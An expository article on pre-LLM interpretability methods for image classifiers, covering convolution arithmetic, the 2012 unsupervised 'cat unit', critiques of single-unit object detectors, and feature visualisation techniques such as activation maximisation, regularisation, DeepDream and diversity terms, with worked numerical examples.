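# Explaining image classifiers before large language models: saliency maps, feature visualisation and concept labels

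## What an image classifier computes and what there is to explain

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "fire engine". For most of the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs rather than from a programmer. Such a network can label an animal correctly without giving a reason. From about 2009 researchers built tools to provide some kind of explanation. These tools produced pictures that strongly activate one part of a network, heat maps over a photograph, or words for what a part responds to. The most famous part is a unit from 2012 that responds to cats. The network's arithmetic determines what "responds" means here and what a heat map shows.

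### From pixels to a unit's response

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The basic operation on this grid is the convolution, which *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains step by step. A small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds the products.

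Take a grey patch of four rows and six columns, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 9 (white), and a 3x3 filter:

```
patch                  filter
1  2  8  9  9  1       -1  0  1
1  1  9  9  8  2       -1  0  1
2  1  8  9  9  1       -1  0  1
1  2  9  8  9  2
```

The patch shows a bright vertical bar between darker strips. When the filter lies over the top left corner, the right-hand column of covered pixels adds 8 + 9 + 8 = 25, the left-hand column takes away 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the middle column counts for nothing. The result is 21. The filter fits in four places across and two down, which gives eight results:

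```
21  23   1  -23
22  22   0  -21
```

The numbers are large where brightness rises from left to right, close to zero inside the bar, and strongly negative at the bar's right edge. Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Here it turns -23 and -21 into 0. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, preferred ReLU to smoother functions because it made training several times faster.

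The filter together with its ReLU is a unit, also called a neuron, and the grid of eight numbers is the unit's activation map for this patch. Saying that the unit responds to dark-to-bright edges means that its map has numbers like 22 where there is such an edge and numbers near 0 elsewhere. It doesn't imply that the unit recognises edges. Krizhevsky and colleagues count each position in a map as a separate neuron, but much of the later work on explanation counts each filter as one unit, which is more convenient for asking what a unit responds to. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which attaches labels to units, counts them this way.

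Pooling usually follows one or more convolutions. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window, so 2x2 windows shrink the map above to two numbers, 23 and 1. This makes the output somewhat less sensitive to small shifts of the image, but it loses information about position, since the 23 could have come from any of the four places in its window. *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) notes that a 2x2 window moved two steps at a time leaves a map with a quarter of its former entries.

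### From units to a class score

A layer consists of many units, each with its own filter, and the next layer takes all their activation maps as input. Each filter in that next layer therefore has a depth equal to the number of maps it receives. In VGG-16, a network from 2014, the last convolutional layer receives 512 maps, so each of its units has 3 x 3 x 512 = 4,608 weights. Each unit's activation map has 14 by 14 entries.

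The part of the image on which one such entry depends is its receptive field. The pooled value 23 depends on a square of 4x4 pixels. Two stacked layers of 3x3 filters reach 5x5 pixels and three reach 7x7, as Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) point out in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, the paper that introduced VGG-16. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general rule. Write *k* for the width of a layer's window and *s* for its stride, the number of steps by which the window moves. Then

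*receptive field* = 1 + the sum over all layers of (*k* - 1) x (the product of the strides of all earlier layers).

Each entry in the 14x14 map from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. The field starts at one pixel, the thirteen convolutions add 180, and the four poolings between them add 15. An entry in the middle of the map can therefore depend on nearly the whole photograph, but pixels near the centre of its field influence it most. The influence falls off from there like a bell curve, and *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. When the map is stretched over a photograph to make a heat map, the bright spot is probably in about the right place, but its outline is unreliable.

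After the convolutions, AlexNet and VGG-16 have a few fully connected layers, in which every unit takes in every number from the layer before. The last of these has one unit for each class, which computes the class score, or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car", the probability of "cat" is about 0.88.

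Explanations mostly use the score rather than the probability. Suppose the score for "dog" falls from 3 to 1 while the score for "cat" stays at 5. The probability of "cat" rises to about 0.98, though the evidence for a cat has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the score for this reason, and they found that images generated to raise the probability were less clear.

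Nearly all the methods also use gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is how much the output changes per unit of change in that input, when the change is small. The pooled value 23 above came from rows one to three and columns two to four of the patch. Adding 0.1 to any one of the three pixels in column four raises the value to 23.1, so each has a gradient of +1. The three pixels in column two each have a gradient of -1. The other ten of the sixteen pixels in the receptive field have a gradient of 0, including those in column three, where the bright bar begins, because the filter's middle weights are zero and the other results in the pooling window are too small to be the maximum.

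The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. The filter's result at the top right was -23, which the ReLU turned into 0. A small change to any pixel leaves the output at 0, so the gradient there is 0 too, although a large enough change to the same pixels would raise the output above 0. For a whole network, a procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient of a class score with respect to all 150,528 inputs in a single backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same procedure to compute gradients with respect to the weights instead of the pixels.

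### ImageNet and the networks that recur

ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web whose labels people checked by hand. It started in 2009 with over 3 million images, when, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), commonly used collections had tens of thousands. By August 2014 it held about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which describes the yearly competition built on it. "Trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the competition's smaller 2012 set, which has 1,000 categories and roughly 1.3 million training images. More than 100 of those categories are dog breeds (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). A network needs detailed information about features such as muzzles and fur to tell the breeds apart, so many of its units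 may well respond to them.

Each photograph in the classification task has one label, even if it shows several objects. The competition therefore reported the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five most probable labels.

Four networks from this competition appear often in work on explanation. AlexNet, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. A variant of it won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and made convolutional networks the standard. VGG-16 has a simple design, with sixteen layers that have weights and 3x3 filters throughout, but it is large, at 138 million weights.

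*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes Inception, which runs 1x1, 3x3 and 5x5 filters side by side within a layer and joins their outputs. Its first version, GoogLeNet, has 22 layers and a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet, which adds the input of each small block of layers to the block's output, so that the block only has to learn a correction to its input. This change allowed the researchers to train networks of up to 152 layers, and an ensemble of these networks won the 2015 competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

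### What there is to explain

Anyone with a copy of one of these networks can print every weight and every intermediate number, but the full printout would be too long for a person to use. VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, performs 19.6 billion multiplications and additions for one image, by He and colleagues' count. An explanation therefore has to leave out almost everything, and what it should keep depends on why somebody wants it.

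One reason to explain a classifier is debugging. A network can get the right label from the wrong part of the picture, for instance from the sofa on which cats tend to sit, and measuring its accuracy on similar photographs will not reveal this. In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet competition added a task that also required the object's location, to test whether programs had learned the object itself rather than its surroundings. A second reason is trust, since a person who acts on a classifier's output would like to know when it is likely to be wrong. A third is scientific curiosity, which the builders of these networks shared. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that it was still questionable whether Inception owed its quality to the principles that had guided its design.

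These purposes lead to three different questions, which call for different tools.

A saliency map is a heat map over one photograph, meant to explain why the classifier gave that image a particular label. Bright areas are supposed to mark the pixels or regions that mattered to the class score. The map applies only to that photograph and that class. It also shows only location, so a bright patch over a cat's ear could mean that the network depends on the ear's outline, the texture of the fur, or its colour.

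The question "What does this unit respond to?" is about the unit's behaviour across all images. The answer may be a feature visualisation (an image that a computer generates to make the unit respond strongly), the top-activating images (the photographs in a collection to which the unit responds most strongly), or a label such as "cat". Simonyan and colleagues likewise distinguished general explanations from explanations of a single image, producing both a generated picture of a class, not tied to any one photograph, and a map for a given photograph. Knowing that a unit responds to cats does not show that it affected the label given to a particular image.

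*Does the network use a given human concept?* To find out, a researcher picks a word, such as "striped", and checks whether anything in the network corresponds to it. Often no single unit does. Zhou and colleagues score units one at a time, but note that past work found concepts aligned with combinations of several units. For example, one unit might respond to fur and to carpets, and another to pointed ears and to roof gables. If each unit gives 5 when it responds and 0 otherwise, adding 0.6 times the first response to 0.8 times the second gives 3 for a carpet, 4 for a gable and 7 for a cat. The pair (0.6, 0.8) is a concept direction for "cat", and in a real layer it would be a list of several hundred numbers. The researcher then measures how much a class score depends on moving the layer's activations in that direction. This gives one number for each pair of concept and class, but only for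 concepts someone thought to test.

### Plausible and faithful

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" mainly because of the sofa cushion. A correct heat map would centre on the cushion, but it would look like a malfunction. Almost everyone would be satisfied with an incorrect map that neatly outlined the cat.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the two properties plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their paper is about language software, but the definitions also apply to images. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that an explanation can be objectively true and still unfaithful if the model reached the same answer in another way. The outline could therefore be unfaithful even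 though it really does contain a cat.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right can only measure plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. If people do better with an explanation than without one, that does not prove that it reflects how the model works either. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

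Jacovi and Goldberg also call strict faithfulness a "unicorn", because they think any explanation short enough to read loses information and must go wrong on some inputs. They seem right, given how much a heat map leaves out, so faithfulness is a matter of degree and can vary with the network and the image. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests make different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

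Images have a practical advantage over text because researchers can change pixels by small amounts, while a word is either there or not. A heat map can also be checked. Erasing a region it marks as important should lower the class score, and erasing one it marks as unimportant should barely change the score. With the cat on the sofa, covering the cushion would show that the heat map's outline is false. The check's weakness is that it treats each region of an image as contributing independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report from the literature but do not endorse.

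## How a unit that responds to cats was found

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) found the cat unit in an experiment at Google and Stanford University, described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. Their network learned from unlabelled frames of YouTube videos and was not a classifier. The researchers then tested its units on labelled pictures of cats and selected the one that did best. The press described this as a computer teaching itself what a cat is.

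### Grandmother neurons

The question behind the experiment came from neuroscience. In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin independently suggested that single neurons, or small groups of them, might represent whole objects or people in the brain. Lettvin's example was a cell that responds to a picture of one's grandmother, and such cells became known as "grandmother neurons". *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the idea was hard to test until researchers could record from single neurons in epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. Le and colleagues cite recordings that Quiroga and colleagues published in 2005, including those of a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

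The nicknames oversimplify what these neurons responded to. The Aniston neuron did not fire when she was pictured with Brad Pitt, but it did respond to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow by herself. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, but also, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* describes another that fired for the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but for no other landmark. A patient can look at only a limited number of pictures, so each nickname depends partly on which ones the researchers happened to show. In an artificial network, researchers can test every unit on as many images as they like.

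Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a unit of this kind could arise from unlabelled pictures. They argued that if it could, it was possible in principle that a baby learns to group faces because it has seen many of them, without guidance or rewards.

### Ten million frames without labels

The researchers took one colour frame, 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Similar work at the time typically used images of 32 by 32 pixels. A standard face detector found a face in fewer than 3% of 100,000 small patches from the frames, so faces were not especially common.

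The network was a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is trained to turn its input into a code and then reconstruct the input from that code. "Sparse" means that training also favours codes in which few units respond. The network had nine layers, arranged in three stages of three. In each stage, the first layer applied filters. The second pooled neighbouring filter results by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, whereas the networks in the previous section keep the maximum. The third adjusted each value for the average and strength of the values around it, so that local contrast counted for more than overall brightness.

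Leaving aside a small constant, training made the following sum as small as possible for each stage:

*cost* = *squared reconstruction error* + 0.1 x *sum of the pooled responses*

The second term encourages similar filters to group together. Suppose two filters respond to an image with values of 3 and 4. If they feed the same pooling unit, its response is the square root of 9 + 16, so the term is 5. If they feed separate pooling units, the term is 3 + 4 = 7. The term is therefore smaller when filters that tend to respond together share a pooling unit. That unit then gives similar values for slightly different versions of a shape. The training objective does not refer to cats, faces or any other category.

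Each filter covered only a small window, 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage. Every position had its own weights, unlike in a convolutional layer, which uses the same weights at every position. Le and colleagues considered separate weights closer to biology, and they let the network learn to tolerate changes other than shifts. Each unit was therefore tied to one position in the image and gave one number per image instead of an activation map.

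The network had separate weights for every position, which brought the total to a billion, compared with around 10 million in the other large networks that Le and colleagues cite. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total, and each copy of the network was split across 169 machines.

### Picking the best unit

Training a network does not show what each unit responds to, so the researchers needed labelled pictures to find out. They collected 10,000 pictures of cat faces from an existing dataset and drew 18,409 other images at random from ImageNet. For each unit, they found the lowest and highest response to these pictures and tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between. A response above the threshold counted as "cat". Each unit's score was its accuracy at its best threshold, and the cat unit is the one with the highest score.

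Always answering "no" is right for 64.8% of the pictures, because that many show no cat. The face test had the same proportions, with 13,026 faces among 37,000 images. Le and colleagues report these accuracies:

| | Cats | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit of the untrained network | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Best unit of the first layer | 67.1% | 71.0% |
| Best linear filter | 67.8% | 74.0% |
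| Best unit without contrast normalisation | 69.3% | 78.5% |
| Best unit | 74.6% | 81.7% |

The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for cats, 74.8% for the best unit and 67.2% for the best linear filter. The linear filters were 100,000 random patches from the training images. The researchers measured how similar each patch was to every test image and kept the patch that separated the two groups best.

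At 74.8% accuracy, the unit makes about 7,160 mistakes on the 28,409 pictures. Always answering "no" makes 10,000, and the best template makes roughly 9,150, so the unit is a clear improvement but far from a reliable cat detector.

The score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the unit and its threshold using the same pictures on which they measured its accuracy. Among so many units, some will do well by luck. However, the best unit from an untrained network, chosen in the same way, reached only 66.0%, so luck probably explains little of the gain.

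A more serious problem seems to be that the cat pictures came from one collection and the other images from another. A unit that responded to close-up portraits of any furry animal might therefore have achieved much of the same score. Le and colleagues report no separate test on dogs or foxes.

As a control for the face unit, the researchers removed every training image in which the face detector found a face, then retrained the network. The accuracy of the best unit fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the accuracy of the best template. This is good evidence that the unit became selective for faces because the videos contained them. The paper describes no equivalent control for cats.

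### Two ways of looking at the unit

Accuracy on a test for cats doesn't show exactly what the unit responds to. Le and colleagues therefore examined the unit in two ways that later researchers also used.

One method was to sort the test images by the unit's response and look at the highest-ranked ones, called its top-activating images. These are real photographs, so they are easy to interpret. However, Le and colleagues warn that the method may fit noise. The top few images are the extremes of a large set, and some may be there because of an accident of lighting or background.

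The top images also depend on the dataset. More than a third of the pictures in the cat test show cats, so about the same share of the top images would show cats even if the unit's response had nothing to do with them. A property missing from the dataset cannot appear among the top images, however strongly the unit would respond to it. The top images give no information about the middle of the unit's response range, where most pictures lie.

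The other way was to compute an optimal stimulus, the image that makes the unit respond most strongly:

*x\** = the image *x* that maximises *f(x)*, subject to ||*x*|| = 1

Here *f(x)* is the unit's response, and ||*x*||, the norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values. The condition is necessary because stronger contrast alone can raise a response. For example, the 3x3 edge filter of the previous section has columns of -1, 0 and 1, and doubling every pixel value doubles its result, so without a limit there would be no best image. The optimal stimulus for a single filter is a picture of the filter itself. If pixel values count as differences from grey and the norm is fixed at 1, the best image for the edge filter has -0.41 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 0.41 on the right, and the filter's result is 2.45.

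A unit several layers up has no such simple solution, so Le and colleagues had to search by changing an image in small steps along the gradient while keeping its norm at 1. They note that this search can end in a local optimum, an image that no small change improves although a quite different image would produce a stronger response. For the cat unit, the search produced a blurry cat face. Later researchers added constraints that make such images look more natural.

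The two methods fail for different reasons, so cat faces from both are stronger evidence that the unit responds to cats than either result alone. Neither method rules out that the unit also responds to something else, because the optimal stimulus is only one image and the photographs came from a set the researchers had put together to test for cats.

### "It basically invented the concept of a cat"

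Jeff Dean, one of the researchers, described it that way to Markoff (2012), whose New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* made the experiment famous. Markoff wrote that the network did what millions of people do with YouTube and "looked for cats". Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, compared the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week, and the Los Angeles Times article *Google's artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats* reported a similar comparison with an infant.

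Some news reports got details wrong. Smithsonian Magazine wrote that training took 10 days, when it took three. The researchers had picked the videos at random, but 9to5Google wrote that the images came from "YouTube videos about cats", which would make the result much less surprising. Andrew Ng, who led the project with Dean, was more careful than most of the coverage, telling Markoff that likening the network's parameters to synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy".

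One problem with the claim that the network learned the concept of a cat is that the concept came from the researchers. They had noticed that body parts and pets were the most common objects in the videos, suspected that the network had learned them, and built tests for human bodies and cat faces. Such a test can only confirm or reject a category that somebody has already thought of. According to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), the same network also responded to a pattern that looked like a cross between an ottoman and a goat, for which nobody had a dataset.

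One unit also probably doesn't contain the whole concept of a cat. Dean guessed that the network had other units for side views of cats. Selecting the best unit draws attention away from the others, and several units together might well separate cats from other pictures better than any one of them.

Finally, Le and colleagues did not try ablation, which would have meant setting the unit to zero to see what changed. They could have done this when they later put a classifier for about 20,000 ImageNet categories on top of the network. The test would have shown whether the classifier relied on the cat unit to recognise cats. Their results show that the unit's response correlates with the presence of cats, but not what role the unit plays in the network.

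Other engineers were most interested in the classifier's accuracy, which was 15.8%, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and learned from labelled images only, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any unlabelled images. Dean and Ng, however, credited the unlabelled data for the improvement.

Despite these objections, training without labels did produce a unit that separates cat faces from random pictures better than templates or untrained units do, which many researchers did not expect in 2012.

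### Cats among the alarms

In the test, 35% of the pictures showed cats. Cats are much rarer in most collections of photographs, so a picture that produces a response above the threshold is less likely to show a cat there than in the test.

Le and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, so assume for the sake of an example that the unit responds above its threshold to 74.8% of cats (its hit rate) and stays below it for 74.8% of other pictures (its rate of correct rejections). Assume also that cats appear in 1% of images. Then among 10,000 images:

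- 100 show cats, and the unit responds to about 75 of them.
- 9,900 show no cat, and the unit responds to about 2,495 of them.

That makes about 2,570 alarms, of which 75, or 3%, are for images of cats. With the same unit and threshold but the proportions of the original test, 62% of the alarms would be for images of cats. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of images that show a cat.

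A higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms, but the unit would then miss more cats. To judge whether a unit is a "cat detector", we therefore need to know at least the share of cats it detects and the share of its detections that are cats. Top-activating images give a rough estimate of the second share at a very high threshold, but no estimate of the first.

### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

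In an earlier paper, some of the researchers behind Network Dissection did not choose the concept beforehand. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network with AlexNet's design that had been trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. The photographs were labelled only by scene, not by the objects in them.

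For each unit, the researchers searched about 200,000 images for those that produced the strongest responses. They covered small patches of these images one at a time to find which part the response depended on. In the last pooling layer, this part was on average 72 pixels wide, although the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide. They showed the relevant regions of the top 60 images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers described in their own words what the regions had in common and marked the images that did not fit. The unit's precision was the share of images that fit. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

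Many units in the last pooling layer responded to objects. Fifteen had labels for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, and each lamp unit responded most to a particular type of lamp. In a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, 15 of the 256 units in this layer responded to dogs, which fits the many dog breeds among ImageNet's classes.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why units detected these objects and not others. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, but at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it is the best clue. Units seem to form for objects that help to tell scenes apart. This link to the task makes the case for object units stronger than the case for the cat unit. But it is only a correlation, and 115 of the 256 units in the layer did not detect objects at all.

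In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) objected in detail to the reliance on 60 images. They ran AlexNet on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. One unit in its first fully connected layer looked like a perfect example of a detector, since 59 of its top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. Zhou and colleagues required only 75%. But the photographs included 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold just below the top 60 catches only 5% of them. The unit did not respond at all to 72 of the Monarchs.

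Gale and colleagues then looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate plus the correct rejection rate, minus 1. A unit that responds at random scores 0, and a perfect detector scores 1. The butterfly unit scored 0.82, so most Monarch images activated it above this threshold. However, about 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else.

The 99% is weak evidence against the unit, because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. Even if a unit had 95% hits and 95% correct rejections, about 97% of the images it flagged would be false alarms at that base rate. The 5% is not damaging either, because even a perfect detector could fit only 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs into its top 60 images. The spread of the unit's responses to Monarchs, from its maximum down to zero, is better evidence against it. A stricter test is whether the unit responds more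 strongly to every Monarch than to any other picture, as a true grandmother unit would. In the best case Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet's hidden layers, another unit that favoured Monarchs, only 8% of the Monarchs drew a stronger response than all the pictures of other things.

Their test differs somewhat from the original method because they counted ImageNet classes, while Zhou and colleagues had workers describe image regions in their own words. A worker might have labelled the butterfly unit "orange wings". Zhou and colleagues also tested units beyond the top 60 images, on 8,220 scene photographs with every object marked, and they describe the performance of many units there as very high.

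Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a question of terminology. They interpret the butterfly unit as responding to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

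## Generating images that excite a unit

Le and colleagues produced their blurry cat face by activation maximisation, a search that works for a class score as well as for a unit. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique, and later researchers call the resulting pictures feature visualisations. They have a clear advantage over top-activating photographs because they mostly contain what the search added to raise the unit's response. If a photograph shows a cat on a sofa, the unit may have responded to either.

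### Following the gradient

Unlike training, which changes a network's weights to suit the images, activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase a unit's output. It uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the unit's output with respect to every pixel, changes each pixel a little in the direction that raises the output, and repeats both steps with the new image.

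Erhan and colleagues started from random pixel values. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, and they stopped when the unit's output hardly rose any more. They had trained their networks on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. Such a search can end in a local optimum, so they ran it from nine random starts. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units in its layer and found that most patterns were specific to the unit they were made for.

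Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to an ImageNet classifier in 2013. They did not fix the norm but subtracted a penalty for it:

*I\** = the image *I* that maximises *S(I)* - λ||*I*||²

Here *S(I)* is the class score and λ (lambda) is a number the researcher chooses. The search began with an image of zeros, and the researchers added the average training image to the result.

The 3x3 edge filter from the first section, with its columns of -1, 0 and 1, shows how the penalty works. With λ = 0.1, the gradient for a right-hand pixel with value *x* is 1 - 0.2*x*. If each step adds the whole gradient, the pixel goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.8 and 2.44, and approaches 5, where the gradient is zero. The left-hand pixels approach -5 and the middle ones stay at 0. Without the penalty, the outer pixels would keep moving away from zero.

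Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the class probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from scores, but they note that this may simply be because the softmax makes the search harder. They add that maximising the probability works well if a strong model of natural images guides the search.

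### Why the plain method produces noise

On a large network, the plain method produces an image full of fine patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to them, but a person can't recognise much. *Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but layers whose filters or pooling windows move more than one pixel at a time seem to be an important part of the cause.

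Take a row of seven pixels and a filter with three weights, all equal to 1, that moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 count twice, so the gradient of the three results added together is

```
1  1  2  1  2  1  1
```

Although the filter responds only to brightness, the first step from a plain grey row produces stripes. In two dimensions the overlaps form a grid, and a deep network has several layers with such overlaps.

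These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same search to produce adversarial examples on purpose. The noise therefore does excite the unit most, but it is not very useful to someone who wants to know how the unit responds to photographs. The remedies all push the search towards images that look more like photographs, so the researcher's choices also shape the picture.

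### Making the images legible

The simplest remedy is to penalise squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of noise, such as 4 6 4 6 4 6, these add up to 20. In a row that contains an edge, such as 4 4 4 6 6 6, they add up to only 4, so the penalty steers the search towards the edge.

Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. If each pixel becomes the average of itself and its two neighbours, the contrast within the noise shrinks from 2 to 0.67. But the two pixels on either side of the edge also change, from 4 and 6 to 4.67 and 5.33, so whiskers and outlines become less sharp too. A blurring filter that preserves edges reduces this damage slightly. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a combination of several such measures, called regularisers, that gave clearer images than earlier work.

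Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. A pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the filters then loses most of its effect. In the row of seven pixels, a shift by one pixel moves the double counting to the neighbours, so over many steps the inner pixels each average about 1.5 per step and the stripes fade. But a cat's ear shifted three pixels to the left still looks like an ear. For most of their images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, followed by another small shift.

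A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The researchers also made the search adjust the strength of each wave instead of the pixels, and they scaled the waves so that fine detail changes more slowly than broad shapes.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. A plain step adds 1 and 3, which changes the difference between them by 2. Now write the pixels as *m* + 0.1*d* and *m* - 0.1*d*, where *m* is their average and *d* controls their difference. The gradient is 4 for *m* and -0.2 for *d*. A step of half that size adds 1.99 to the first pixel and 2.01 to the second, so both brighten almost equally. The search can still reach every image, and fine detail can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards it. *Feature Visualization*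 reports that this produced much better pictures, and faster, but does not settle whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different optima.

The strongest remedy is to add a second network that has learned what photographs look like. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues used a generator network that turns a list of numbers into an image. The search changes only that list, using the gradient passed back from the unit through the classifier and then the generator. The images look almost real. The generator worked well for new datasets too, and somewhat well for classifiers of a different design.

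*Feature Visualization* warns that when a learned generator produces the picture, it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. If the generator has learned that fur usually comes with eyes, it might draw eyes for a unit that responds only to fur. Real photographs have the same weakness, since a photograph of a cat may also show the sofa it is sitting on. A blurrier picture made with a weaker regulariser may well be better evidence of what the unit responds to.

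### DeepDream

The best-known images of this kind come from DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published at Google in 2015, but they explain very little about single units. DeepDream starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever an entire layer responds to, by increasing the sum of the squares of all the layer's responses. If one response is 5 and another is 1, the gradients of their squares are 10 and 2, so the stronger response gets five times the weight in the change to the image. A cloud that slightly excites a unit for dog faces can therefore turn into a dog face.

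The same researchers introduced the random shifts described above. The later work on single units grew out of DeepDream. A post by Google Research (2017), also titled *Feature Visualization*, reports that the pictures showed edges in the first layers of Inception, then textures, patterns, and parts of objects in later layers.

### A unit for cats and cars

A single picture may not be enough to describe a unit in a larger network, even though Erhan and colleagues' nine searches, which all gave the same result, suggest that it is. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe unit 55 in a late layer of Inception, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

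Suppose this unit's response is 10 for the best possible cat face and 9 for the best possible car front. A search that starts from random noise and raises the response step by step ends at one of the two. A perfect search always ends at the cat, and a researcher who sees only that picture would report that the unit detects cats.

To find the other peaks, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and added a diversity term, which lowers the total when the images resemble each other. They compared the images by texture. For every pair of units in a layer, they multiplied the two activation maps position by position and added up the products. This gives a table of which features occur together in an image, but not where. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their tables, which is 1 if the mix of features is the same and 0 if the images share no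 features.

Suppose two cat faces produce a total response of 20, while a cat face and a car front produce 19. Without the diversity term, the search selects the two cats. If the two cats have a similarity of 1, the cat and the car have a similarity of 0.2, and the term subtracts five times the similarity, the two cats score 15 and the cat and the car score 18, so the search selects the cat and the car.

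For unit 55, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* lists cat legs but no foxes, so even for this much-discussed unit the description depends somewhat on who looks at the pictures. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle feature common to cats and cars, because the images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies rather than something in between. Another Inception unit responds to several kinds of ball, but it isn't polysemantic because the balls are related.

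Diverse images can also correct the description of an ordinary unit. The single image generated for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. The top-activating photographs confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, the diversity term can add unrelated things, including eyes, to make the images differ, so the photographs are still needed as a check.

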